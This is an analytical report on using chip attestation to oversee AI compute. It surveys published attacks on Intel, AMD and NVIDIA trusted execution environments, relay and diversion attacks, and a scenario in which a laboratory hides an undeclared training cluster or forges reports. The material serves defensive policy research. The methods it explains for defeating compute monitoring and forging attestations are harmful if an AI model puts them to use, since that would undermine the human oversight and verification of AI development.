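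*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concedes that the whole approach relies on a few firms continuing to dominate advanced chip manufacturing. It also identifies a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture as the most serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari sorts adversaries into companies evading the rules, well-resourced groups and states, and does not treat a cheating chip maker as a separate case.

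*Beyond Training* is more explicit. Ansari considers how each of twenty mechanisms would perform against a state that runs the AI system itself, which is the adversary a treaty body would face, and rates none of them adequate. Attested inference gets a partial rating, in part because such a state could compromise the vendor's keys or attestation service.

### What the vendor signs

The claims that overseers want to make combine four facts that are easy to confuse.

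| What the overseer wants to know | Evidence for it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A signature that leads back to the vendor root certificate | The chip maker |
| The chip loaded this code | The measurement in the signed report | The chip maker for the hash, and whoever reviewed the code for what the hash means |
| A known party holds the chip in a known place | A custody endorsement, a location check or an inspection | The operator, a witness or an inspector |
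| No undeclared chips are doing other work | Sales records, power and heat monitoring, inspections | Nobody at present |

The vendor's signature covers only the first two rows. The signed report has no field for an owner or an address, and the chip could not fill one in reliably because it has no independent way to detect who owns it or which building it is in.

Even the evidence about code is limited. The hardware measures the software it loads, and that software then adds the AI model's hash and the audit score to the signed data. The hash and score are right only if the software works correctly, which is why Jin and colleagues worry about flaws in the wrapper program.

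*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes a similar separation for blockchain networks. Processor makers supply the protected execution and the measurement. Custody, meaning who physically controls the hardware and whether anyone could have tampered with it, needs a separate endorsement. According to the paper, until 2025 people could plausibly argue that a valid report implicitly covered physical integrity. That argument failed when researchers extracted signing keys from servers they had physical access to, an attack that the next section describes.

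CENSUS could confirm that its protected virtual machine on Google's cloud had loaded the firmware Google released, but this did not prove that the machine was in a Google data centre. Google publishes the firmware file, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone could download it, start it on an Intel server in a basement and obtain a report that looks the same as one from Google. The chip would be genuine and the measurement correct, so a verifier that checked only those would accept the report.

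### Connections that end in the wrong place

The same gap affects the connection between the auditor and the server. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a server proves its name with a certificate. "Attested TLS" extends the protocol so that the server also presents a TEE's report. The client then learns the name of the service and what software the protected machine is running, but these two facts may not describe the same machine.

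*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that valid identity and valid attestation are not enough if they describe different endpoints. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of reporting by The Register, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers can exploit this. In a diversion attack, the attacker silently redirects the client from the server it is trying to reach to one the attacker has compromised. The client doesn't notice because the check covers the server's software, not its location. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Sardar and T. Aura also wrote a formal analysis of attested TLS, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, which is cited in the later paper *PRA-TLS*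 (2026).

SC Media reports that researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, for example by having the chip sign data that belongs only to that connection, and that none prevented a relay attack. In a relay attack, the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a relay attack in which the attacker opens its own attested connection to the genuine server. The attacker then reuses the connection data in the server's signed report when it opens a connection with the client. The client sees a genuine report and starts sending data, and the attacker can read both channels.

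Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. *TEE Anchor* distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a nonce, from stronger ones that also bind the server's certificate. According to the paper, attesting after the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys, should prevent relays. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, ties the report to the server's key for the current connection and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Its developers tested it on protected virtual machines from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, so the problem is not specific to Intel or AMD.

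*TEE Anchor* also argues that diversion is dangerous only when the connection ends at a machine that someone can physically attack. If the second machine is genuine, runs the approved software and is in a well-guarded building, the client's secrets are still safe. This seems right for a company that wants to keep its data private, but an overseer may care which machine answered even if no secret leaked. A laboratory could use a genuine machine in another data centre to answer questions addressed to its declared one. The report would be valid and the code correct, but the overseer would be wrong about what the declared machine was doing.

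### Vouching for the holder

A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who physically holds a chip and where. Some cloud services already provide something like it. An AWS Nitro report does this automatically, because only Amazon can issue one. Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate chain to Intel's or AMD's to show that the virtual machine is running in Azure. Google provided no such statement for its Intel and AMD virtual machines when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, although it was reportedly working on one.

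Intel has specified a general version called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each Intel report already includes an identifier for the platform that produced it. The operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifiers in the statement and the report match. Resetting the machine to its factory settings changes the identifier, so the old endorsement no longer applies. This is useful if someone has stolen the machine's keys, because reports forged with the old identity no longer match a current endorsement.

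Hosting companies of any size could sign such statements. But Intel had not released the tools when the post appeared, operators would have to opt in, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent for SEV-SNP.

*TEE Anchor* takes a similar approach across different makers' TEEs, with an organisation endorsing its own machines. The client can reject a machine that does not belong to the organisation it meant to reach, which also protects against relays and diversions. This approach works if the organisation is trustworthy and outsiders cannot get at its machines.

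That condition suits someone renting a server, for whom the cloud provider is a third party with a reputation to protect. In AI oversight, the operator may be the laboratory under inspection, so the endorsement may come from the party with the most to hide. The cryptography would then show only that the laboratory made the statement. A signed statement that chip X is in building Y is still of some use, because it gives an inspector something definite to check and makes a false declaration easier to prove.

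An outsider could vouch for the chips instead. Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain companies, sends people to check that a particular provider controls particular hardware. Its designers also plan levels that use cryptography and continuous monitoring, but at the time of the post only the human checks were operating. The checkers have to verify processors one by one, which would be slow for a large data centre, and the public could not yet search the project's register.

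The location part of custody could be checked by timing a signed reply. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Slow networks and processing can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, at a total cost of under $1 million over several years. NVIDIA's own location tool and the US Chip Security Act, discussed later, also concern where chips are.

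The method locates the signing key, which is normally inside the chip. An attacker who extracted the key could put a copy near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. Even without tampering, the result gives only a region, not a building, and does not identify who holds the chip. The regional logs that AI services offer are even weaker evidence because, as Ansari notes, they record where a service admitted and routed a request, not the hardware that handled it.

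The overseer could also keep its own register of permitted chips, recording each chip's identifier, holder and site, and reject reports from any chip not on it. After the key-extraction attacks, every blockchain network that published a response either already had entry controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network, for instance, automatically admits machines hosted on Azure, relying on Microsoft's signature, but requires a whitelist or a vote for others.

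Ansari rates a chip register as near-term and compares it to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material. The register would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Tracking is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because few factories make them; in 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below the 14-nanometre generation. For the register to work with attestation, each report must identify a chip. Intel's certificates do this, and NVIDIA gives each GPU its own key. On AMD machines, the overseer would have to refuse reports signed with a cloud provider's VLEK, which does not identify the chip.

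A register stops an unlisted chip from passing as a listed one, but it does nothing about an unlisted chip whose owner never sends a report.

### A laboratory that passes every check

Suppose a laboratory has promised under a treaty not to train a certain kind of model. It declares a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, all on the overseer's register and each with a custody endorsement that an inspector has confirmed on site. Every week the overseer sends fresh nonces and receives 20,000 valid reports, all with the approved measurements. The cluster serves an existing model to customers, as declared. In another city, a subsidiary of the laboratory trains the forbidden model on 5,000 GPUs of its own that are not on the register.

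Nothing that the overseer has received is false. The chip makers are honest, nobody has stolen a key, and the custody endorsements are accurate. But each report describes one chip. If D is the set of declared chips and A is the set of all chips the laboratory controls, then checking every member of D establishes nothing about the chips in A that are outside D. The overseer could check the declared cluster every hour without learning about the other one. The second cluster has no need to fake anything, because today's GPUs compute just as well when nobody asks them for a report. (Some researchers propose redesigned chips that would stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would change this.)

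The overseer's best chance may be to count chips. If the chip makers supplied complete sales records, the overseer could subtract from the number sold every chip that had attested and every chip whose owner had documented its destruction. The 5,000 GPUs would be among the remainder, listed under the subsidiary or a dealer, and the overseer could demand that the listed owner produce them. But a report shows only what a chip has loaded when it is challenged, so the subsidiary could pause training, load approved software on the GPUs, answer the challenge and resume. Frequent, unannounced challenges would make this disruptive, particularly for a training run that needs all the chips together. Smuggled chips are harder to find, since the sales record would lead to a previous owner who no longer had them.

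Other evidence comes from outside the chips. Ansari describes infrared imaging that can detect an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity monitoring that can give a rough estimate of its computation. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from weather or molecular simulation, and he found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator was not trying to hide it.

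The laboratory also might not need a second building. Ansari cites a calculation showing that a developer could in theory have split the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each to stay below a reporting limit. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, but nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

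The forbidden model might then improve the laboratory's declared products. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, describe a developer that trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller model that stays under the legal threshold. If the laboratory trained the smaller model on its attested cluster, the reports would correctly show an approved program training a permitted model. The overseer would have to ask where the training data came from, which a dataset's hash does not show.

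Inspectors could find the second cluster by visiting it, but they would need its address. Inspection is the only verification method that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as deployable now. The chemical weapons treaty allows challenge inspections, and an AI treaty could do the same, but someone would need a reason to suspect a particular site. That reason would most likely come from a chip maker's sales ledger. The overseer would then also depend on the chip maker for a complete list of customers, and no signature check would reveal that the maker had left one out.

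## How the technology has been broken

A laboratory that wanted to send false reports could draw on much published research. Since 2018, researchers have copied signing keys out of chips, loaded code the manufacturer never approved, altered memory that a TEE should have protected, and made genuine chips sign measurements of software that was not running.

Most of these attacks assume the attacker already controls the server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. For a bank that rents a server, the attacker would be an intruder or a dishonest employee of the cloud company. In AI oversight, it could be the laboratory under inspection, which controls the hypervisor on every machine it owns.

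### Keys stolen through side channels

Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX made public in August 2018, broke the guarantee that attestation keys stay inside the chip. It used a side channel, a trace that secret data leaves in something an outsider can observe, such as how long an operation takes or what is in the processor's cache (its small, fast working memory). Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work can remain in the cache. Two teams, one at KU Leuven in Belgium and the other spread across Israel, the United States and Australia, independently found that they could recover an enclave's secrets from these traces.

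The attacker needed control of the operating system but no physical access or special equipment. The secrets included the attestation key, which let the researchers sign valid reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel released new microcode, the replaceable low-level code inside a processor, and updated machines received new attestation keys.

SGAxe, published in June 2020 by researchers at the universities of Michigan and Adelaide, used a different side channel to take attestation keys from machines that Intel still rated as fully up to date. Intel again responded with microcode. Because processors signed anonymously at the time, nobody could distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from those of honest machines in the same group.

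Side channels are hard to rule out in advance, but the ÆPIC Leak of 2022 came from a simple failure to clear a register (a small store inside the processor). According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a microcode flaw left old data in part of the register, where software could read it. An attacker could use this to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations without physical access.

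By 2024, there were software attacks on all the main processor TEEs. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists Downfall against SGX and CacheWarp against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler against Intel's TDX in 2024. It also lists HyperTheft, which extracted the weights of AI models from patterns in encrypted data. This attack matters to the developer in the auditor's case, who agreed to the test only because the TEE would keep the weights secret.

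### Code that AMD never signed

Attestation also assumes that the lowest layers of code on the chip came from the manufacturer. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD's processors could accept microcode that AMD had not signed. An attacker needed administrator control of the server but no physical access. Unmitigated Risk notes that the malicious microcode could load under SEV-SNP.

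AMD's mistake was in how it computed the hash. A signature covers a file's hash, not the file itself, so anyone who can construct a second file with the same hash can reuse the signature. AMD built its hash from a function that was designed for another purpose and is safe only if its key is secret, but the key it used was printed as an example in a public standard.

AMD repaired the flaw with new microcode. Its security processor reports the microcode version in each attestation, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the fix. But an overseer that accepted reports from these machines before February 2025 could not have known whether their owners had replaced the microcode beneath the measured software.

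### A circuit between processor and memory

The attacks described so far needed only software. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a memory interposer, a small circuit placed between processor and memory that observes or alters the traffic between them. Memory modules plug into the motherboard, and anyone who can open the case can reach the wires, so a TEE encrypts what it writes to memory.

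This encryption is weaker on servers than it was on PCs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that SGX on PCs could protect only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel dropped the checks that detected altered or replayed memory and adopted deterministic encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result. An observer cannot decrypt the data directly but can see when a value repeats at the same address, and can work out the value if there are only a few possibilities.

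| Attack | Public | Memory | Reported cost or time | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | The ability to corrupt or replay protected memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | A key within 45 minutes, using second-hand electronics | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys |
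| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | False measurements in genuine TDX reports |

(DDR5 is the current generation of server memory and DDR4 the one before it.)

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the device behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks, and only later begins redirecting memory traffic. The attack worked on both SGX and SEV-SNP.

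WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used only passive eavesdropping. SC Media reports that the team could extract a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, and SecurityWeek reports that the machine was in fully trusted status at the time. The team used the key to show that an attacker could fake proof of storage on Crust, a blockchain network that pays computers for storing data. A dishonest laboratory would similarly want a signed statement that a machine is doing a job it is not doing.

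TEE.fail, by an overlapping team, extended the method to DDR5, and therefore to current servers. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated second-hand logic analyser (an instrument for recording electrical signals). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a three-minute attack that also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel, which a laboratory that owns the server can do by installing a kernel of its choice.

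TEE.fail extracted the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys, from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with this key can certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without a TEE. Intel could already do this with its own copy of the key. TEE.fail showed that hobbyists could do it too, using keys from machines they could open.

It also defeated the check on NVIDIA's GPUs without needing NVIDIA's keys. The link between the two reports depends on Intel's signature, so once the team could forge it, nothing tied a GPU's report to a particular server. The team passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as its own, while running GPU workloads without any protection.

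The result against AMD was narrower than some accounts suggest. The TEE.fail team's own summary describes extracting only Intel's attestation keys, although Unmitigated Risk writes that the attack extracted them from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine, despite ciphertext hiding. AMD added that feature to stop the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, and it does not protect against someone monitoring the memory bus.

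Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server line and Xeon 6. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Genuine chips that sign false measurements

Most of the attacks published in 2026 made the chip sign a measurement of software that was not running, without extracting the signing key.

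On AMD's processors, the security processor sets up the protections for virtual machines each time the server starts. It fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The table is in ordinary memory, outside the security processor, so the data has to travel there across the chip's internal connections. Firmware on the motherboard configures some of these connections, and AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted.

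Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes so that the table was never properly filled in, but the processor still reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then read and change the memory of any protected virtual machine, and make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a trusted one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time.

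Three more attacks on the same connections followed from the same university, ETH Zurich, which publishes the family under the name XCA.

| Attack | Public | Access needed | What failed | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | The security processor's setup data never reached memory | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | The security processor changed protected chip settings on the attacker's behalf | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
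| Staleus | 2026 | Hypervisor | The security processor worked from out-of-date memory | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device | The setup data went to the attacker's device instead of memory | One Zen 5 chip |

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026) both report a 100% success rate with no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs a plug-in device, but calls it software-only because the attacker never opens the server. The team used a graphics card, which an AI laboratory's servers have in abundance. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team's test against a protected virtual machine succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose reports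 then described the harmless program.

Such a report would pass all three of the auditor's checks and give no hint of the program that had actually produced the score.

AMD has patched these flaws or scheduled fixes, and its versioned keys are supposed to make the patches effective. Each chip contains a root seed, a secret number from which it derives its signing keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only one of the resulting values. In simplified form, with s₂₅₅ as the root seed,

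sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

and firmware version v receives a key derived from sᵥ. An attacker who steals s₁₀ from version 10 can calculate s₉ and s₈ by hashing it, but cannot calculate s₁₁, because the hash function works in only one direction. When AMD releases version 11, verifiers can demand reports signed with the new key, and the stolen value becomes useless.

Shen and Qin targeted the seed itself on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They combined a firmware-decryption flaw, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without technical details, with missing protections on the fuses that store the chip's secrets. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to install old firmware, but no physical access. With the seed, the attacker can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. The report can then show the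 chip as fully patched when it isn't.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and about the seed extraction in April. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, states that AMD patched the entry point and stresses that the weakness was in the firmware, not the hash chain. That distinction matters for AMD's next design but not much for an overseer with Milan chips on its register, because no update can change a seed that someone has already copied.

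Other recent attacks expose data without forging reports. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets an attacker who controls the host recover an encryption key or take over a protected virtual machine. AMD had already released microcode updates for it in July and October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovers values left in the processor's cache when a virtual machine fails to start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key after modifying the virtual machine to pause at the right moment, but it names an existing technique that a real attacker could use instead. According to the team's page, *SKYFALL*, the attack combined a new finding about the cache with gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier flaws of the same kind.

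### Old memory that passes for new

Intel's TDX does not depend on a separate security processor, and the XCA attacks don't carry over to it directly. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged TDX reports another way, using an interposer that drops selected memory writes (*DDRop*, 2026).

The technology failed to guarantee freshness, meaning that memory holds the latest value written to it. Intel and AMD left this guarantee out of their server designs so they could protect large amounts of memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the result to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a write to memory, the old data remains and still decrypts to valid text, so the processor cannot detect the missing update.

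The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 when the team built ten, excluding research and assembly labour. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device, after which the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers only read data and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that the device is the first interposer to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system as well as read data from it.

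TDX has a default mode and an optional mode with stronger checks on memory. In the default mode, the team could read another virtual machine's memory and switch that machine into debug mode, which is meant for developers and lets the hypervisor copy everything. The team could then restore the original data so that the attack went undetected. The stronger mode blocks these attacks, but it does not stop attackers from replacing the measurement of a virtual machine they control. That would be enough for a dishonest laboratory, which could start its own program, overwrite that program's measurement with the approved program's, and have the processor sign the result.

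SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP and that no simple software patch is feasible. The team has published the board designs and the attack code.

### What a patch can repair

Whether a flaw can be repaired depends mainly on whether it is in code that the manufacturer can replace or in the circuit itself. Chip makers could close Foreshadow, SGAxe, the microcode signing flaw, StackWarp and the XCA attacks, at least in large part, with new microcode or firmware, though sometimes only after several updates. The interposer attacks exploit the way the memory encryption works, which is fixed in silicon on existing processors.

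Even where a patch exists, it has to both fix the vulnerability and replace any keys that leaked before it arrived. Intel and AMD can replace leaked keys because an updated machine receives new ones, and a verifier can reject reports signed with the old ones. This worked reasonably well against Foreshadow and SGAxe. It does not work for a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked, and it gives no lasting protection against TEE.fail, because an attacker can reattach the interposer and extract the new key too. In those cases, the overseer can only stop accepting the chip or control who has physical access to it.

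Versioned keys help against attacks such as Fabricked and Mior, which falsify the measurement without extracting the key from the chip. The key still depends on the firmware actually installed, so an attacker cannot make the report show a newer version. An overseer that learns of a flaw can set a minimum version and reject reports from older firmware. This also rejects honest machines that have not yet been updated, so the overseer may be unable to accept reports from many data centres for weeks.

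Several parties also have to act before the updates are in place. For Mior, AMD lists new firmware for its security processor dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying motherboard firmware only in December. For Skyfall, the microcode has the same date, and the motherboard firmware was due in November. Server makers then have to adapt and distribute the motherboard firmware, and the owner has to install it, which in AI oversight the owner may be in no hurry to do.

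Each repair has also left other flaws for attackers to exploit. Fabricked became public in April 2026 with patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. Mior then broke the same table on the same kind of processor through a flaw that the patch did not address. An overseer can be fairly confident that a patch has fixed a particular flaw, but much less confident that no others remain.

Manufacturers mostly accept responsibility for the flaws that can be patched and not for those that can't. AMD acknowledged BreakFAST and Staleus as within the scope of its protections, whereas Intel and AMD both describe interposers as out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states that AMD plans no mitigation for a reported attack that needs physical access to the motherboard. At least three of the researchers AMD thanks in it also worked on Battering RAM.

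### Why one stolen key can matter everywhere

If an overseer accepts reports from any up-to-date processor of a given make, wherever it is, someone who extracts the key from one of them can use an ordinary computer to sign reports falsely claiming that the approved program is running. The overseer's confidence in every report then depends on the least well guarded chip it accepts.

Let N be the number of chips the overseer accepts and p the chance that someone extracts the key from any given one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody extracts any key is (1 − p)ᴺ, which for small p is very close to e⁻ᴺᵖ. So

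probability of at least one extraction ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ

If a million chips are accepted and each has a one in 100,000 chance of having its key extracted, the expected number of extractions is 10. The probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 99.995%.

Now suppose the overseer accepts only the 20,000 chips on a register of the kind described in the last section. Np falls to 0.2, and the probability falls to about 18%.

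| Accepted chips | Chance per chip | Expected number of stolen keys | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.01 | 1% |

To reduce the risk to 1%, the overseer needs chips that are twenty times more secure with the register, or a thousand times more secure without it. The risk also grows over time. If each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of extraction per year, then after five years the expected number of extractions among the registered chips is 1, and the probability of at least one is 63%.

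Nobody has measured p, and one in 100,000 is only an illustration. The chances for different processors are probably not independent either, because a flaw in one processor is usually present in every processor of the same model, so the chances rise together when someone publishes an attack. They also depend on who has the processor. The chance that a random cloud customer's processor has an interposer on it is tiny, but the chance of extraction may be close to one for a processor that a determined attacker has bought for that purpose. The case without a register is therefore even worse than the calculation implies, because an attacker can buy any accepted model second-hand and take as long as needed to extract its key.

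The register makes a key from an unlisted chip useless, however cheaply the attacker got it. The attacker has to extract a key from a listed chip instead, in a known building that an inspector may visit.

A register also limits the use of each stolen key. An Intel certificate identifies the machine it belongs to, so a stolen key can produce reports for only one machine, and an overseer that compares identifiers would notice the same machine appearing twice. A laboratory that wanted to hide the work of 5,000 of its declared GPUs, with eight GPUs to a server, would need false reports from 625 servers. If extracting each key took the 45 minutes reported for WireTap, the job would take about 470 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work for one person. The work might attract attention, and the time required is a real obstacle, but not a large one for a company that spends billions on computing.

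Anonymous signatures do not have this protection. Under Intel's early scheme, a thief with one key could impersonate any number of machines in its group. A thief could use AMD's VLEK in the same way, since it does not identify the chip. Shen and Qin note that AMD's system delivers the VLEK to each machine protected by that machine's own chip key. Presumably, someone who had extracted the seed of one Milan chip could also recover the provider's VLEK and impersonate the provider's other machines with the same firmware version.

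The calculation applies less well to a laboratory that attacks its own registered chips. It owns all 20,000 and can choose which ones to attack, so p reflects its willingness to attack rather than chance. It also doesn't need to steal a key. With DDRop or an unpatched flaw like Mior, it can make a registered chip sign a false measurement while the chip stays in its listed building, and a check against the register will still show that the report came from the right machine.

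### Whether anyone would use these attacks

A defender of attestation could reply that most of these attacks were carried out by university researchers on their own servers. SecurityWeek considers StackWarp unlikely to be used in the wild, since the attacker would need privileged control of the host. This is persuasive for ordinary cloud customers, because a large cloud company would risk its business by reading one customer's data, and its staff rarely have both the access and the motive.

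The argument still has some force in AI oversight if the laboratory rents its computers. Its engineers may control their own virtual machines but not the hypervisor or the motherboard firmware, and they cannot put a circuit board into someone else's server. The laboratory would need an accomplice at the cloud company. If it owns the data centre, or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, its normal operations already include the access that these attacks require and outsiders usually lack.

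Open research found these flaws, and manufacturers usually fixed the patchable ones before or soon after publication. This counts in the technology's favour, since few other methods of oversight have had so many capable people trying to break them and publishing the results. But disclosure can take months. ETH Zurich's researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public heard of it. For BreakFAST, the interval was from 26 September 2025 to 12 May 2026. These delays protect ordinary customers while the manufacturer prepares a fix, but in the meantime an overseer could be accepting reports that several people know how to forge. A government or a laboratory with its own security researchers might also have found the flaw earlier and told nobody. The next section, on who decides when a chip is trustworthy, discusses SGX.Fail, an earlier study of how long such gaps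 last in practice.

Publication has also made the attacks cheaper. The reported cost of an interposer for server memory has fallen from about $170,000 to under $1,000 and then to $159. These figures are not strictly comparable because the last covers only parts, and a working attack also takes skill. But the designs for DDRop are free to download, and Shen and Qin have released the code for a complete attack on Milan.

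The published accounts of these attacks describe only demonstrations by the researchers themselves, not use against real oversight. This is weak reassurance, because attested AI oversight consists mostly of prototypes and there has been little to attack. A successful forgery would also look like an ordinary valid report, and an attack like DDRop might leave no trace for the victim to find. The closest test so far comes from blockchain networks that relied on TEEs to protect money. BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month, used TDX to keep the operators of its machines honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade on them without being detected, but they do not report that anyone had done so.

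*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated security checks on a company's secret source code inside a TEE, so that the company can prove the results without revealing the code. Imamura assumes that the company may cheat, but leaves physical attacks on the hardware out of the formal analysis. Because of TEE.fail, Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machine. A regulator could do this for a safety test that fits on one server, but it could hardly take over a cluster of 20,000 GPUs. There it would have to rely on locks, cameras and inspectors in a building that the laboratory runs.

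## Who decides what counts as secure

Intel and AMD announced no fix for the interposer attacks of 2025. An auditor who checked a server's trusted status after the papers came out would have got the same result as before, because the status only shows whether a machine has the updates its maker has released. Whether an attack leads to an update depends largely on the product's threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks the maker says the product resists. The chip maker writes the threat model and decides the status, and both decisions affect people who had no part in them.

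### The replies to the interposer attacks

On 30 September 2025, AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack was "outside the scope of the published threat model for SEV-SNP". Four weeks later, AMD responded to TEE.fail the same way in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stating that "physical vector attacks are out of scope".

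Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM together, writing that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access, and that it had said so in a 2021 publication. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws that many organisations use to decide what to patch. When Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to current servers, Intel said their work did not change this position.

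Both firms responded the same way to DDRop in September 2026. SC Media reports that they acknowledged the findings and placed the attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access.

Intel and AMD also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, found that a malicious cloud host could infer data inside a TDX virtual machine from cache behaviour and timing. According to the paper, Intel responded that software inside the TEE can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance, and AMD classed the same techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. Whoever writes the auditor's test program would therefore have to make sure that its memory accesses did not reveal the developer's weights or the test questions.

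### Why the boundary is where it is

The main technical reason Intel and AMD left out freshness checks is the size of server memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI adds in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that Intel dropped memory integrity in the second version of SGX to make it faster and to let an enclave's memory change while it runs.

These checks take more work as memory grows, as a simplified design shows. The processor could keep a counter for every 64-byte block of memory, raise it with each write, and include it when checking the block, so that old data would fail the check. But if the counters are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore old counters along with the old data. The processor then needs more counters to protect the first set, and so on, until the last layer is small enough to keep inside the chip. If one block of counters covers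 eight blocks in the layer below, a memory of n blocks needs about log₈ n layers.

| | 512 MB (SGX on PCs) | 1 TB (SGX on servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks to protect | 2²³, about 8 million | 2³⁴, about 17 billion |
| Layers of counters | 8 | 12 |
| Memory the counters take up | About 73 MB | About 146 GB |

In the worst case, a single read requires a check at every layer. Real designs avoid many of these checks by keeping recently used counters in the processor's cache, but a customer would still pay for memory it could not use and for a slower server.

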